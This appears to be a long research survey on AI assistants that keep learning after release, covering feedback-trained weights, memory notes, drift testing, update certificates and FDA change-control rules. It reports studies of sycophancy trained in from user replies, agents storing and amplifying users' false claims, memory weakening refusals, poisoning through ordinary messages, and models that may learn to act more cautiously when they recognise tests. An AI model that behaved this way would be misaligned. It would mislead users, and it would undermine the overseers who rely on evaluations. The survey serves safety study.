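2. A judge model reads the letter and the reply, and gives the letter a score of +1, 0 or −1. Its instructions count any request for a change as negative, so the letter gets −1.
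3. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Use plain paragraphs and a conversational tone."
4. A teacher model reads the original request with the hint added and calculates how probable each part of the letter would now be. In the March version, the teacher was the same model that had written the answer.
5. The server saves the result as a training sample. Once it has 16 samples, it trains the weights on them, starts answering with the new weights and clears the samples.

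The score applies to the whole letter, while the hint shows which words to change. For each token v among the four that the model considered most likely at a given point, the hint produces this signal:

A(v) = s(v) × clip(log(q(v) / p(v)), −1, 1)

Here p(v) is the model's original probability for the token, q(v) is the teacher's probability after reading the hint, and s(v) is p(v) divided by the total original probability of the four tokens. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −1 and 1. In this simplified example, only two tokens are likely where the letter's first list begins.

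| Next token | Model, p | Teacher, q | Log of q / p | After clipping | Share, s | Signal, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet point | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Training makes the bullet point less probable and "The" more probable. Meanwhile, the score of −1 makes every token in the letter less probable, including the good ones. The two signals enter one loss with equal weight:

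loss = score loss + hint loss

A thank-you would usually produce only a score. In the March experiments, training on both scores and hints worked much better than training on scores alone. The model started at 0.17 on a measure of how well its answers matched the user's preferences. After 16 updates, it reached 0.23 with scores alone, 0.72 with hints alone, and 0.81 with both.

The judge's input includes the agent's answer and the owner's reply, but not the request that came before them. Its instructions are to assess whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent, and they don't mention truth or harm. Suppose an owner asks whether two medicines are safe together, the agent correctly warns against combining them, and the owner replies, "Stop lecturing me and just say yes." The instructions count that reply as a change request, so the judge would probably score the warning −1. The hint might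 even recommend answering without warnings.

Actions have a similar problem. When the agent runs a command, its result takes the place of the owner's reply, and the judge's instructions treat a result without errors as a success. A command that deleted the wrong file would therefore probably earn +1.

### The student, the grader and the teacher

Wang and colleagues tested the system with a language model playing users who worked on school maths problems. A student wanted help with homework that would not look AI-written. A teaching assistant then graded the homework and wanted detailed, specific comments. Finally, a teacher wanted friendly, patient comments on the student's strengths and weaknesses. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The May version reports how many sessions each method needed to match the users' preferences.

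| Method | Average sessions needed |
|---|---|
| One shared model, trained by all three users | 10.3 |
| A separate model trained by each user | 15.0 |
| Memory systems | 14.5 to 15.1 |

When each user trained a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. For the student, it took 19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0, a system that stores facts from conversations and looks them up later.

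Sharing a model helped. Some of the gain probably came from more data, since the shared model had learned from about 31 sessions (3 × 10.3) by the time it matched the users' preferences, while each separate model had learned from 15. But the three separate models needed 45 sessions in total, so what the shared model learned from one user probably also helped it with the others. A student who wants natural explanations and a teacher who wants friendly comments both want less stiff writing.

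The student's case shows what can go wrong when a reward comes only from a user's wishes. In a published example, the agent solves a problem before training in short steps with bold type. After training, it writes a casual paragraph that ends, "So the answer is 10 times." This is an improvement by the student's standard, but the casual style is meant to mislead the teacher, whose interests the student's feedback doesn't reflect. Many people ask for casual writing for innocent reasons, and their requests would produce the same training signal.

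The May version is inconsistent about this student. Its main text describes a student who doesn't want to appear to use AI, but the published instructions for the simulated student forbid asking the agent to hide its help or make the work look like the student's own, and say to ask for a clear explanation instead. The figures may therefore come from a more honest student than the one in the main text.

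Even the teacher's preference for kinder comments had a questionable effect. Before training, one comment read, "Correct answer: 189 hours." The trained model praised the student at length and added that converting weeks to days was a step "many students miss", though nothing in the homework supported this. The student's answer was right, so the example doesn't show whether the model would go easy on mistakes.

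Wang and colleagues measured only how quickly the agent satisfied its users. They did not test whether it remained honest, still refused harmful requests or changed its behaviour towards one user because of another's replies. In the March version, the language model that played the users also scored the answers, so the scores came from the same model whose replies had trained the agent. The March experiments also used no KL penalty to limit drift.

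### Sharing a model with other people

When users share a model, one person's replies change everyone's assistant. The student's feedback trains the same weights that the teacher later uses to review the student's work. The three preferences could coexist in this experiment because the requests were different, and the model could easily distinguish homework help from grading. A harder test would be two users who want opposite things from the same request, such as one who wants frank criticism of a business plan and one who wants encouragement.

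If the model couldn't tell these users apart, it would have to compromise or favour whoever supplied more data. If it could, it might be frank with one and flatter the other, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did with its gameable users. The second outcome would probably look like a complete success when measured by Wang and colleagues' average number of sessions.

Sharing also makes poisoning easier in a small group. If three users are equally active, each supplies about a third of the training samples. Poisoning takes no technical skill, because ordinary replies are enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from live conversations risks poisoning and loss of privacy.

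The system offers less privacy than Gboard's federated learning because the server must read the conversations to score them. In the March version, the server kept full logs and deleted them at each update, but this did not remove what the model had learned from them.

### Learning from the next message without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no judge and no hints. After the user replies, the same model goes back over its answer with that reply in view. For each token y in the answer, the training signal is:

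A(y) = log P(y, knowing the reply) − log P(y, without the reply)

In OpenClaw-RL's example, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Given this complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the words after "YES", so training discourages them.

The team trained on 14,000 real conversations between users and older OpenAI models, chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on the other main tests rose slightly too. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7% on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at the hard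 questions. None of the main tests measured whether the models still refused harmful requests.

The method also adapted quickly to a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It matched, and sometimes beat, a model whose prompt fully described the user's preferences. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences in turn without losing the earlier ones.

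Irrelevant replies had little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the signal was close to zero for every token, because the new question had no bearing on the email. A change of subject sometimes produced a weak positive signal. OpenClaw-RL has a judge score such replies, and its instructions count moving on as success but an unrelated message as neutral. The judge could therefore mistake an owner who gave up on a bad answer and moved on for a satisfied one.

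A harmful reply can still be highly relevant. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users might reward misleading or forbidden answers and that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model reads with the reply, but did not test the idea.

The underlying theory makes the problem clear. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the signal for a whole answer is:

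log P(answer, knowing the reply) − log P(answer, without the reply) = r − log Z

Here r is how much this user values the answer, and Z is a normalising term. Training therefore favours answers that this user values. This can encourage sycophancy, as approval ratings did in GPT-4o, if the user values agreement more than correction.

How much a model learns from a false correction depends on whether it gives in to the correction. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and a simulated user then contradicted each answer. On average, the models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. Even a neutral "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers.

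The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the task was hard enough that they were right only about 60% of the time before any pushback, so they may give in less often on clear facts. But the result suggests that training on users' replies could make a temporary mistake permanent. When a model gives in during an ordinary chat, the mistake can end with the chat, but a model that also trains on the user's reply may become less likely to give the correct answer next time.

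### Sycophancy saved in notes

An agent can also carry a mistake into later conversations without any training. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files, which may include a profile of the user, general notes and reusable instructions called skills. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents save a user's questionable claims and rely on them later, a behavior it calls persistent sycophancy.

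Each of their 1,600 tasks begins with a five-message chat in which the user makes a claim. The researchers then delete the chat history and ask three neutral questions in a new conversation, so the agent can remember the claim only through its own notes. In one task, the user says that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent adds this preference to the user's profile. Later, when the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

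The team ran the tasks with 16 models on both OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, another personal agent. A separate language model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The failure rate is the average of these four measures.

| Runs | Claim not saved | Claim saved |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Newest versions from four developers | 16.8% | 40.8% |
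| Their predecessors | 47.3% | 75.9% |
| Later questions on a different subject | 17.8% | 43.4% |

Newer models did much better overall, but a saved claim still more than doubled their failure rate. The comparison could exaggerate the effect of the notes, because an agent that saves a claim may already be more inclined to agree with it. However, the gap was still 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when the runs also shared the same model and agent.

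The agents often changed a claim as they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25.0%, the note didn't make clear that the claim had come from the user. The user's wording also affected whether OpenClaw saved a claim. It saved 7% of claims presented as personal opinions and 77% of those presented as a procedure for future tasks.

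Mao and colleagues tried several corrections with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows failure rates for OpenClaw when the later questions were on the same subject.

| Correction before the later questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 31.6% |
| The agent receives an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 29.4% |

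Asking the agent to fix its notes helped, but after two requests 76.5% of the saved claims were still in the files. A strong instruction not to save the claim cut OpenClaw's saving rate from 23.6% to 13.9%. Across all tasks, the instruction lowered the failure rate from 36.5% to 29.9%, below the 32.6% for runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

### When true notes do harm

An accurate note can still mislead an agent that retrieves it in the wrong situation. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such retrievals. Most memory systems look for notes whose meaning is close to the current request, but a related note is not always appropriate. An agent that remembers a user is impatient might reasonably shorten an explanation, but it shouldn't skip a safety check before changing a company's software.

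The researchers placed notes directly in OpenClaw's memory folder and compared the agent with the same models running without memory. The tool-setting columns show how often the model chose settings that didn't suit the task, such as weaker checks or no way to undo a change.

| Model | Sycophancy, no memory | Sycophancy, OpenClaw memory | Unsuitable tool settings, no memory | Unsuitable tool settings, OpenClaw memory |
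|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.5% | 88.0% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 33.5% | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 42.0% | 22.9% | 77.1% |

Memory increased both problems in every model, though by very different amounts. The tests deliberately used notes that could mislead an agent, so the figures do not measure how often these problems occur in daily use.

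Memory also weakened refusals. In another test, a malicious user first told the agent about an innocent-sounding hobby, job or project, then made a harmful request that seemed to fit it. On average, the six models complied with 3.1% of harmful requests without memory and 19.9% with OpenClaw's memory. A model can therefore start complying with some requests it refused in testing, even if its weights never change.

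Zhang and colleagues' defence is a filter, MemGate, that runs before the model reads any notes. It compares each candidate note with the current request and lowers the ranking of notes that look related but don't belong. When OpenClaw used GPT-4o mini, the filter cut inappropriate use of notes from an unrelated part of the user's life from 27.0% to 3.5%, and compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent's score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. The filter takes up 35.1 MB, which is small enough to store on a laptop or phone.

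### Readable notes or changed weights

These studies weaken the case for text memory but do not overturn it. An owner who reads a note may not recognise it as a problem, especially if it records something the owner believes. The agent may also have removed the wording that marked the statement as an opinion. But someone can still compare the note with the original conversation, and software can filter it out of a particular answer. OpenClaw-RL has no comparable way to switch off one lesson in the weights.

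Asking the agent to delete a note is unreliable, but the owner can delete it from the file directly. Rolling back the weights also discards everything useful the model has learned since, and in a shared model it would undo other users' training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that training a model's weights on a user's preferences sometimes worked better than giving it a written description of them, so some habits may be easier to train than to describe. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, models each trained on a single user's replies needed about as many sessions as memory systems did. Notes therefore seem better for simple preferences such as tone and length, because they work about as quickly and are easier to correct.

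The choice is less clear when an agent uses both. Suppose OpenClaw saves a note that its owner dislikes warnings, and the model then leaves them out of its answers. If the owner responds well, OpenClaw-RL rewards those answers and trains the habit into the weights. The owner could later delete the note, but the model might still leave out the warnings.

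## Testing a model that changes after release

Google can test each new Gboard model centrally, but when every phone trains its own model, there is no single version to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want testers to study how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves on release day. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

### Why release tests expire

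When a model keeps learning after release, its release test results still hold for any behaviour that later training doesn't change, but the tests can't show which behaviours those will be.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, security professionals with a good reason to ask often object to its refusals. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who object are usually honest, and it gradually refuses less. Its result on the malware test then no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

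Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after its training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. The change was harmless, but few testers would have thought to check for it. Filters outside the model can become outdated too. Developers set them up using the released model, so after the model changes, the filters may miss new kinds of failure or block answers that the model has learned to give correctly.

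### Mapping the behaviour a system can reach

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses). They want testers to find out before release which combinations of these the system could develop and how likely each one is. They call this landscape characterisation.

Testers would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories of use. The inputs could come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from tasks the system chooses for itself. At regular intervals, the testers would pause learning and run ordinary tests. If 12 of 1,000 copies start helping with fraud during six simulated months, the estimated risk over that period is 1.2%, and the histories of those 12 may show what kind of use led to it. Testers could also measure how much effort an attacker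 needs to corrupt a well-behaved copy.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated users are. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, two language models playing the same user rarely gave similar ratings, so it may be difficult to simulate six months with an owner realistically. A system might also behave differently if it recognises the simulation as a test.

### Forecasting where one assistant is heading

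Trajectory forecasting predicts how a single assistant will change during use. Testers can train a second model on simulated histories that record the system's state, what happened next and how its behaviour changed. This monitor might estimate a 20% chance that an assistant's refusal rate will fall below a set limit within a month. The phone could then pause learning before that happened. For the estimate to be useful, about one in five assistants with that forecast should cross the limit.

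Pacchiardi and colleagues think mapping is more useful against accidental drift. They think forecasting is more useful against attacks, because a monitor might recognise an unusual series of messages. They cite one example of forecasting, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in a conversation. The language model's weights don't change during that conversation, so the example is weak evidence that anyone could forecast the effects of months of training on a phone.

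### Sensitivity and attractors

Forecasting works only if similar assistants with similar experiences stay similar. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially:

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

Here d₀ is the initial difference between two systems, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which the difference grows. If differences double every night, two assistants that start 0.001 apart are about 1 apart after ten nights. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about three nights. Meteorologists have the same difficulty forecasting the weather, even though they understand the equations well.

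The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are states it tends to settle into. The owner with the business plan, for example, could train the assistant either to agree or to criticise. If every simulation happened to start with criticism, the testers would never see the sycophantic outcome.

Testing can find a history that leads to a bad outcome, but it can't prove that none exists, however many histories turn out well. An attacker can also search for rare sequences of messages that lead to a bad outcome.

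Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that these problems may be unavoidable in any general-purpose learning system, but want to gather evidence from current systems before deciding. They also suggest designs that are easier to predict, such as update rules that make differences between systems shrink over time (a negative λ). A developer could stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts remain reliable, or pause and reverse learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. These measures would be voluntary unless the law required them.

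Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that output filters are not enough. They expect filters to remain useful against clearly harmful answers but to miss some new behaviour or catch it too late. Testers already fine-tune models before release to see how badly they could behave, but Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that such tests ignore the particular experiences a system will have in use. The outside post *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, on the forum LessWrong, recommends work on these proposals but leaves open whether anyone can overcome the two obstacles.

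A simpler alternative is to test the system after every update, as researchers do with systems that learn a few well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this ideal but impractical for general assistants that learn separately for each user.

### Ten billion answers a night

If ten million devices update their models every night and the provider tests each new model on 1,000 prompts, it must generate and grade ten billion responses a night. If each device uploads a 160 MB adapter, the size of Apple's, the uploads total 1.6 million gigabytes a night, and the adapters may reveal private text. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026) raises the possibility that half of all adults, roughly three billion people, will have an assistant that keeps learning. The same test would then take three trillion responses a night.

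The provider could test a sample, but this would show only how common a problem is. If 1,000 of the ten million assistants had gone badly wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

Each phone could instead test its own model. At 20 tokens a second, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens take about 83 minutes, and 200 take about 17 minutes. The phone also has to grade the answers. For this, Chan suggests probes that read the model's internal activations, which can match language models as classifiers with a fraction of the compute. The probes should read the activations just before the answer, because in tests by Cao and colleagues, probes at the end of the request did not detect the loss of refusals.

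Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when they should. A phone could use it to run the earlier test for sycophancy without knowing which answer is correct. Neither method had been applied to continual learning when Chan proposed them, and Chan doubts they would be enough.

### What 200 prompts can show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of relevant requests. The chance that it passes all of 200 randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. A perfect score on 200 prompts therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

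| Prompts passed without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Across ten million devices, even a test that is rarely wrong will be wrong many times. If 100,000 updated models each failed on 1.5% of harmful requests, about 5,000 of them would still pass the 200-prompt test. If a phone rejected such a model but tested a similar one every night with new prompts, it would have a 78% chance of accepting one within 30 nights.

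A rule that allows no failures would also reject many good models. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 at least partly fulfilled 0.7% of the harmful requests in tests by Cao and colleagues. At that rate, the original model would fail a test of 200 random prompts about three times in four. A better test compares the new model's answers with those of the released version.

These figures also depend on the prompts resembling what the owner asks. Chan warns that a model may adapt to the test if the prompts are the same every night. This can happen even if the prompts never enter the training data, because the phone keeps only the updates that happen to pass.

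### Certified limits on what an update changes

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, developed a test that compares a model before and after an update. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect and publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would reveal any later edit. After training, both versions answer requests outside the declaration, and the share of decisions that differ is called leakage. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If leakage is low enough, the update receives a certificate that its leakage is below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

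The main tests used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 areas. One update trained a model to answer medical questions, another to answer legal ones, and a third to classify science and technology news as business. The table shows the percentage of other decisions that changed. Anchoring adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's answers on ordinary questions in the same format.

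| Update | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 7B, anchored | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Rerunning the old models with different batches changed at most 1% of decisions. The news update affected other tasks so much partly because the training data always listed science as option D and business as option C, so the models learned to choose C elsewhere. Average accuracy could hide such changes. Qwen's accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points after the medical update, although 7.7% of its answers there switched between right and wrong.

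None of the ordinary updates in the table received a 5% certificate. All six anchored versions did when the anchoring strength was suitable, each needing between 200 and 1,750 test questions. Anchoring removed part of Qwen's small medical improvement, and it mostly failed to make updates to a Mistral model certifiable.

To certify a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, any valid method needs at least 149 questions without a change, by the same arithmetic as in the 200-prompt test. Usama and Qadir's most efficient method needs 172, but it lets the tester watch the results and stop early. Doing this with an ordinary test is risky. When Usama and Qadir recalculated a standard limit after every five questions, they wrongly certified 33% of simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

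Reusing the same questions causes a similar problem. If a phone adopts an update because it passed, the next model depends partly on those questions, so they no longer test it independently. Usama and Qadir recommend fresh questions each time or a stricter standard that covers every possible sequence of decisions. If the phone accepts or rejects one new model each night, the number of possible sequences doubles nightly. For a 2% limit, the stricter standard therefore adds at least 34 questions to the test every night. After a year, the test would need more than 12,000 questions, even if no answer ever changed.

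The certificates are also much less useful for a chat assistant than for multiple-choice questions. Running the unchanged model with a different batch size changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's open-ended chat answers and 11.4% of Llama's, because small numerical differences grow over a long text. No update could qualify for even a 10% certificate for chat. Refusals were more stable. After the medical update, 1.4% to 2.1% of refusal decisions on 720 unsafe prompts changed, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when the old models were rerun. Cao and colleagues also found that medical questions did little damage to refusals, so this stability may not extend to general conversation.

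A certificate can be valid even when the model has changed seriously in one area. One anchored update that altered factual knowledge changed only 5.3% of Qwen's other decisions overall, but about 90% of those in one group of related questions. A phone should therefore test refusals, honesty and other important behaviour separately. Declaring where a personal update should apply would also be hard, since an owner's preference for short answers, for example, affects nearly every request.

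### A cap on drift from the tested version

A phone could also reject any update whose KL divergence from the released model is too high. It can calculate this without grading answers. Across 256 updated models, Usama and Qadir found that leakage closely followed KL divergence on the requests that should not have changed (a rank correlation of 0.94). They also proved that a decision can change only if:

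KL ≥ g² / 2

Here g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its two most likely choices. If the old model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, g is 0.8, and the KL divergence must reach 0.32 before the decision can change. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, a divergence of 0.0008 may be enough.

Capping the average divergence is therefore not very safe. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 prompts could come from tiny changes everywhere, or from 27 firm refusals turning into compliance while everything else stays the same. In the experiments, models with an average between 0.01 and 0.03 had leak rates from 1.4% to 5.2%. A separate limit for each important prompt would catch more harmful changes, but it would restrict improvements just as much.

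The choice of prompts for measuring divergence also matters. The results from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that a phone could use its owner's data. But when Usama and Qadir strongly penalised divergence on the training prompts, they mostly prevented the models from learning the news rule. Penalising divergence on general chat text barely reduced leakage. A phone would do better to measure divergence on the kinds of requests where the model's behaviour needs protecting, such as harmful requests.

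Tests should always compare the updated model with the released model, not with the previous night's version. If each nightly update may change up to 5% of decisions, the limits add up to 100% after 20 nights and no longer guarantee anything. In a test with four anchored updates in a row, adding the separate limits allowed up to 12.0% drift for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%.

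### Staged upgrades and rollback

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete system of checks on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate module with numbered versions. A new version first passes checks on its inputs, permissions, behaviour and ability to recover from failure. It then runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and afterwards in shadow mode, where it receives the same inputs as the old version but doesn't control the robot. If it passes, it replaces the old version, and the system keeps monitoring it and can switch back.

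The table gives the results after six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs.

| Measure | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged system avoided unsafe activations but improved the score by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.4 for immediate upgrades. This gap could be partly due to chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. The candidates were also unusually bad, because Qin and colleagues had deliberately put faults in 24 of the 42.

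The initial checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. Twelve of the blocked versions had changed their inputs or asked for extra permissions, which was detectable from the module's description. A LoRA adapter has no description of its effects on honesty or refusals. The other six blocked versions had clear behavioural faults, which are closer to alignment drift. The six faulty versions that passed had only slight faults. In a separate comparison with the sandbox, shadow running supplied 40% of all detections, including unstable repeated attempts that the sandbox had missed entirely.

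A phone could test a new model by having it answer the owner's requests in the background while showing the owner only the old model's answers. This would test the model on realistic requests, but it would roughly double the computing needed to answer them, and the phone would still have to determine which differences between the two models' answers matter.

When Qin and colleagues disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings after an upgrade, rollback restored safe operation about 80% of the time. Restoring an adapter file should be more reliable because it returns the weights exactly to their earlier values. Thirty saved adapters of 160 MB each would take up 4.8 GB. The phone should also keep the original model, because drift may have started before the oldest saved adapter, as the GPT-4o rollback showed.

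Rolling the model back to a saved version can't undo emails the assistant has already sent. Any notes the assistant wrote also remain, and they could influence the restored model and its later training. The saved versions themselves may retain information from messages the owner has since deleted.

### Trusting a device's report

A provider could ask each phone to report only whether its updated model passed the test. When the concern is accidental drift, most owners have no reason to fake the result, and a rise in failures could indicate a problem with the training method. But an owner who wants an assistant without refusals could fake a pass by running the test on the original model and then using a different one.

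Trusted hardware might stop a phone from running weights that haven't been tested. A protected part of the phone's processor could run the test and sign the result together with a hash of the tested weights. The assistant would then load only weights that matched a signed result. Gboard's newest training system already uses such hardware on servers, but a phone would have to protect a whole language model while testing it. Hardware protection can fail, and it would do little to stop an owner who can copy the weights from running them with other software.

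The provider could also send fresh prompts each night, after the phone has submitted the hash of its new weights. The phone then could not train the model on the prompts before the test, and the provider would avoid the statistical problem of reusing questions.

Even honestly reported test results may mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a learning model could learn to recognise formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. Test prompts that resemble the owner's normal messages would be harder to recognise. The initiative also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but says researchers don't yet have mature tools for this.

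### Bounded and unbounded updates

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes between bounded updates, which keep a system within some distance of the version its developer tested, and unbounded updates, with which it can drift arbitrarily far from that version. The post treats this distinction as a matter of degree, and separately discusses whether people can read what the system has learned.

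A LoRA adapter's low rank doesn't limit how much updates can change the model, because the adapter's weights can still grow large. A cap on KL divergence from the released model, enforced before every update, would limit how far the model's outputs can shift on the prompts the phone checks.

According to the post, AI companies will probably avoid releasing systems with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, especially if safer designs can do most jobs. This is less certain for open models, since anyone could release one that learns without limits, and companies might feel pressure to follow if it proved much more capable. Difficult research might also require unbounded learning. In that case, the post suggests, companies could keep the learning system internal and regularly release tested snapshots of it. Users would then get a fixed model again, which would learn nothing about them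 between releases unless it kept notes.

Even with bounded updates, an assistant that has built up months of memories may be difficult to test. Testers could invent a set of memories of the same size, but they would struggle to reproduce how one experience led to another. They could also test real assistants at intervals, but this would cost much more.

The post also describes possible benefits for alignment. Readable memories would give monitors more evidence about what an assistant knows and intends. An assistant that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest. Developers could correct a newly discovered fault through further training soon after it appeared, which might work better than adding another instruction to the system prompt. However, the post warns that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach alignment equally well.

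## Medical-device and EU rules for AI that keeps learning

Developers of chat assistants can mostly decide whether to test for drift and limit it, but makers of medical devices have less freedom. In the United States, device makers can get approval for changes to a model before they make them, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea.

### What a device maker must plan in advance

A maker normally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining the device's model can be such a change. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three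 parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan might cover better accuracy from new data or support for another camera, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that this version has the same three parts and is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself.

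The maker must keep the test data away from the people and programs that develop the model. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. If a change fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA also asks how the maker will stop anyone from tampering with the training data, and whether it has a rollback plan.

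The FDA's guidance is not binding, but the underlying law generally bars a maker from selling a device after departing from its approved plan. The FDA can seize the device or go to court.

### A patient monitor and a lung scan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while still catching nearly as many real emergencies as the original. If the new version passes testing, the maker can release it without another application.

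In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no method for testing this ability, so the maker can't advertise it without applying again, even though it could help patients.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through the process. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when the extra information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

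| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 points worse on either measure. Both intervals lie entirely above −10, so it passed. The result doesn't show that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. A slightly worse version could also have passed.

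### Automatic and local changes

Fibresolve's developers made one change and tested it before release. The FDA's guidance also covers software that updates itself, although the agency considers this more complex. The agency suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can change, and encourages them to discuss such plans with it before applying.

A plan must also state whether every device will receive the same change. If devices will differ between hospitals or patients, the maker must explain which local conditions justify this and how often it will update them. In another hypothetical example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a certain condition at particular sites. The maker can release the site-specific versions if they pass the planned tests. If it has to judge the results against a reference standard that differs from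 the plan's, it must apply again.

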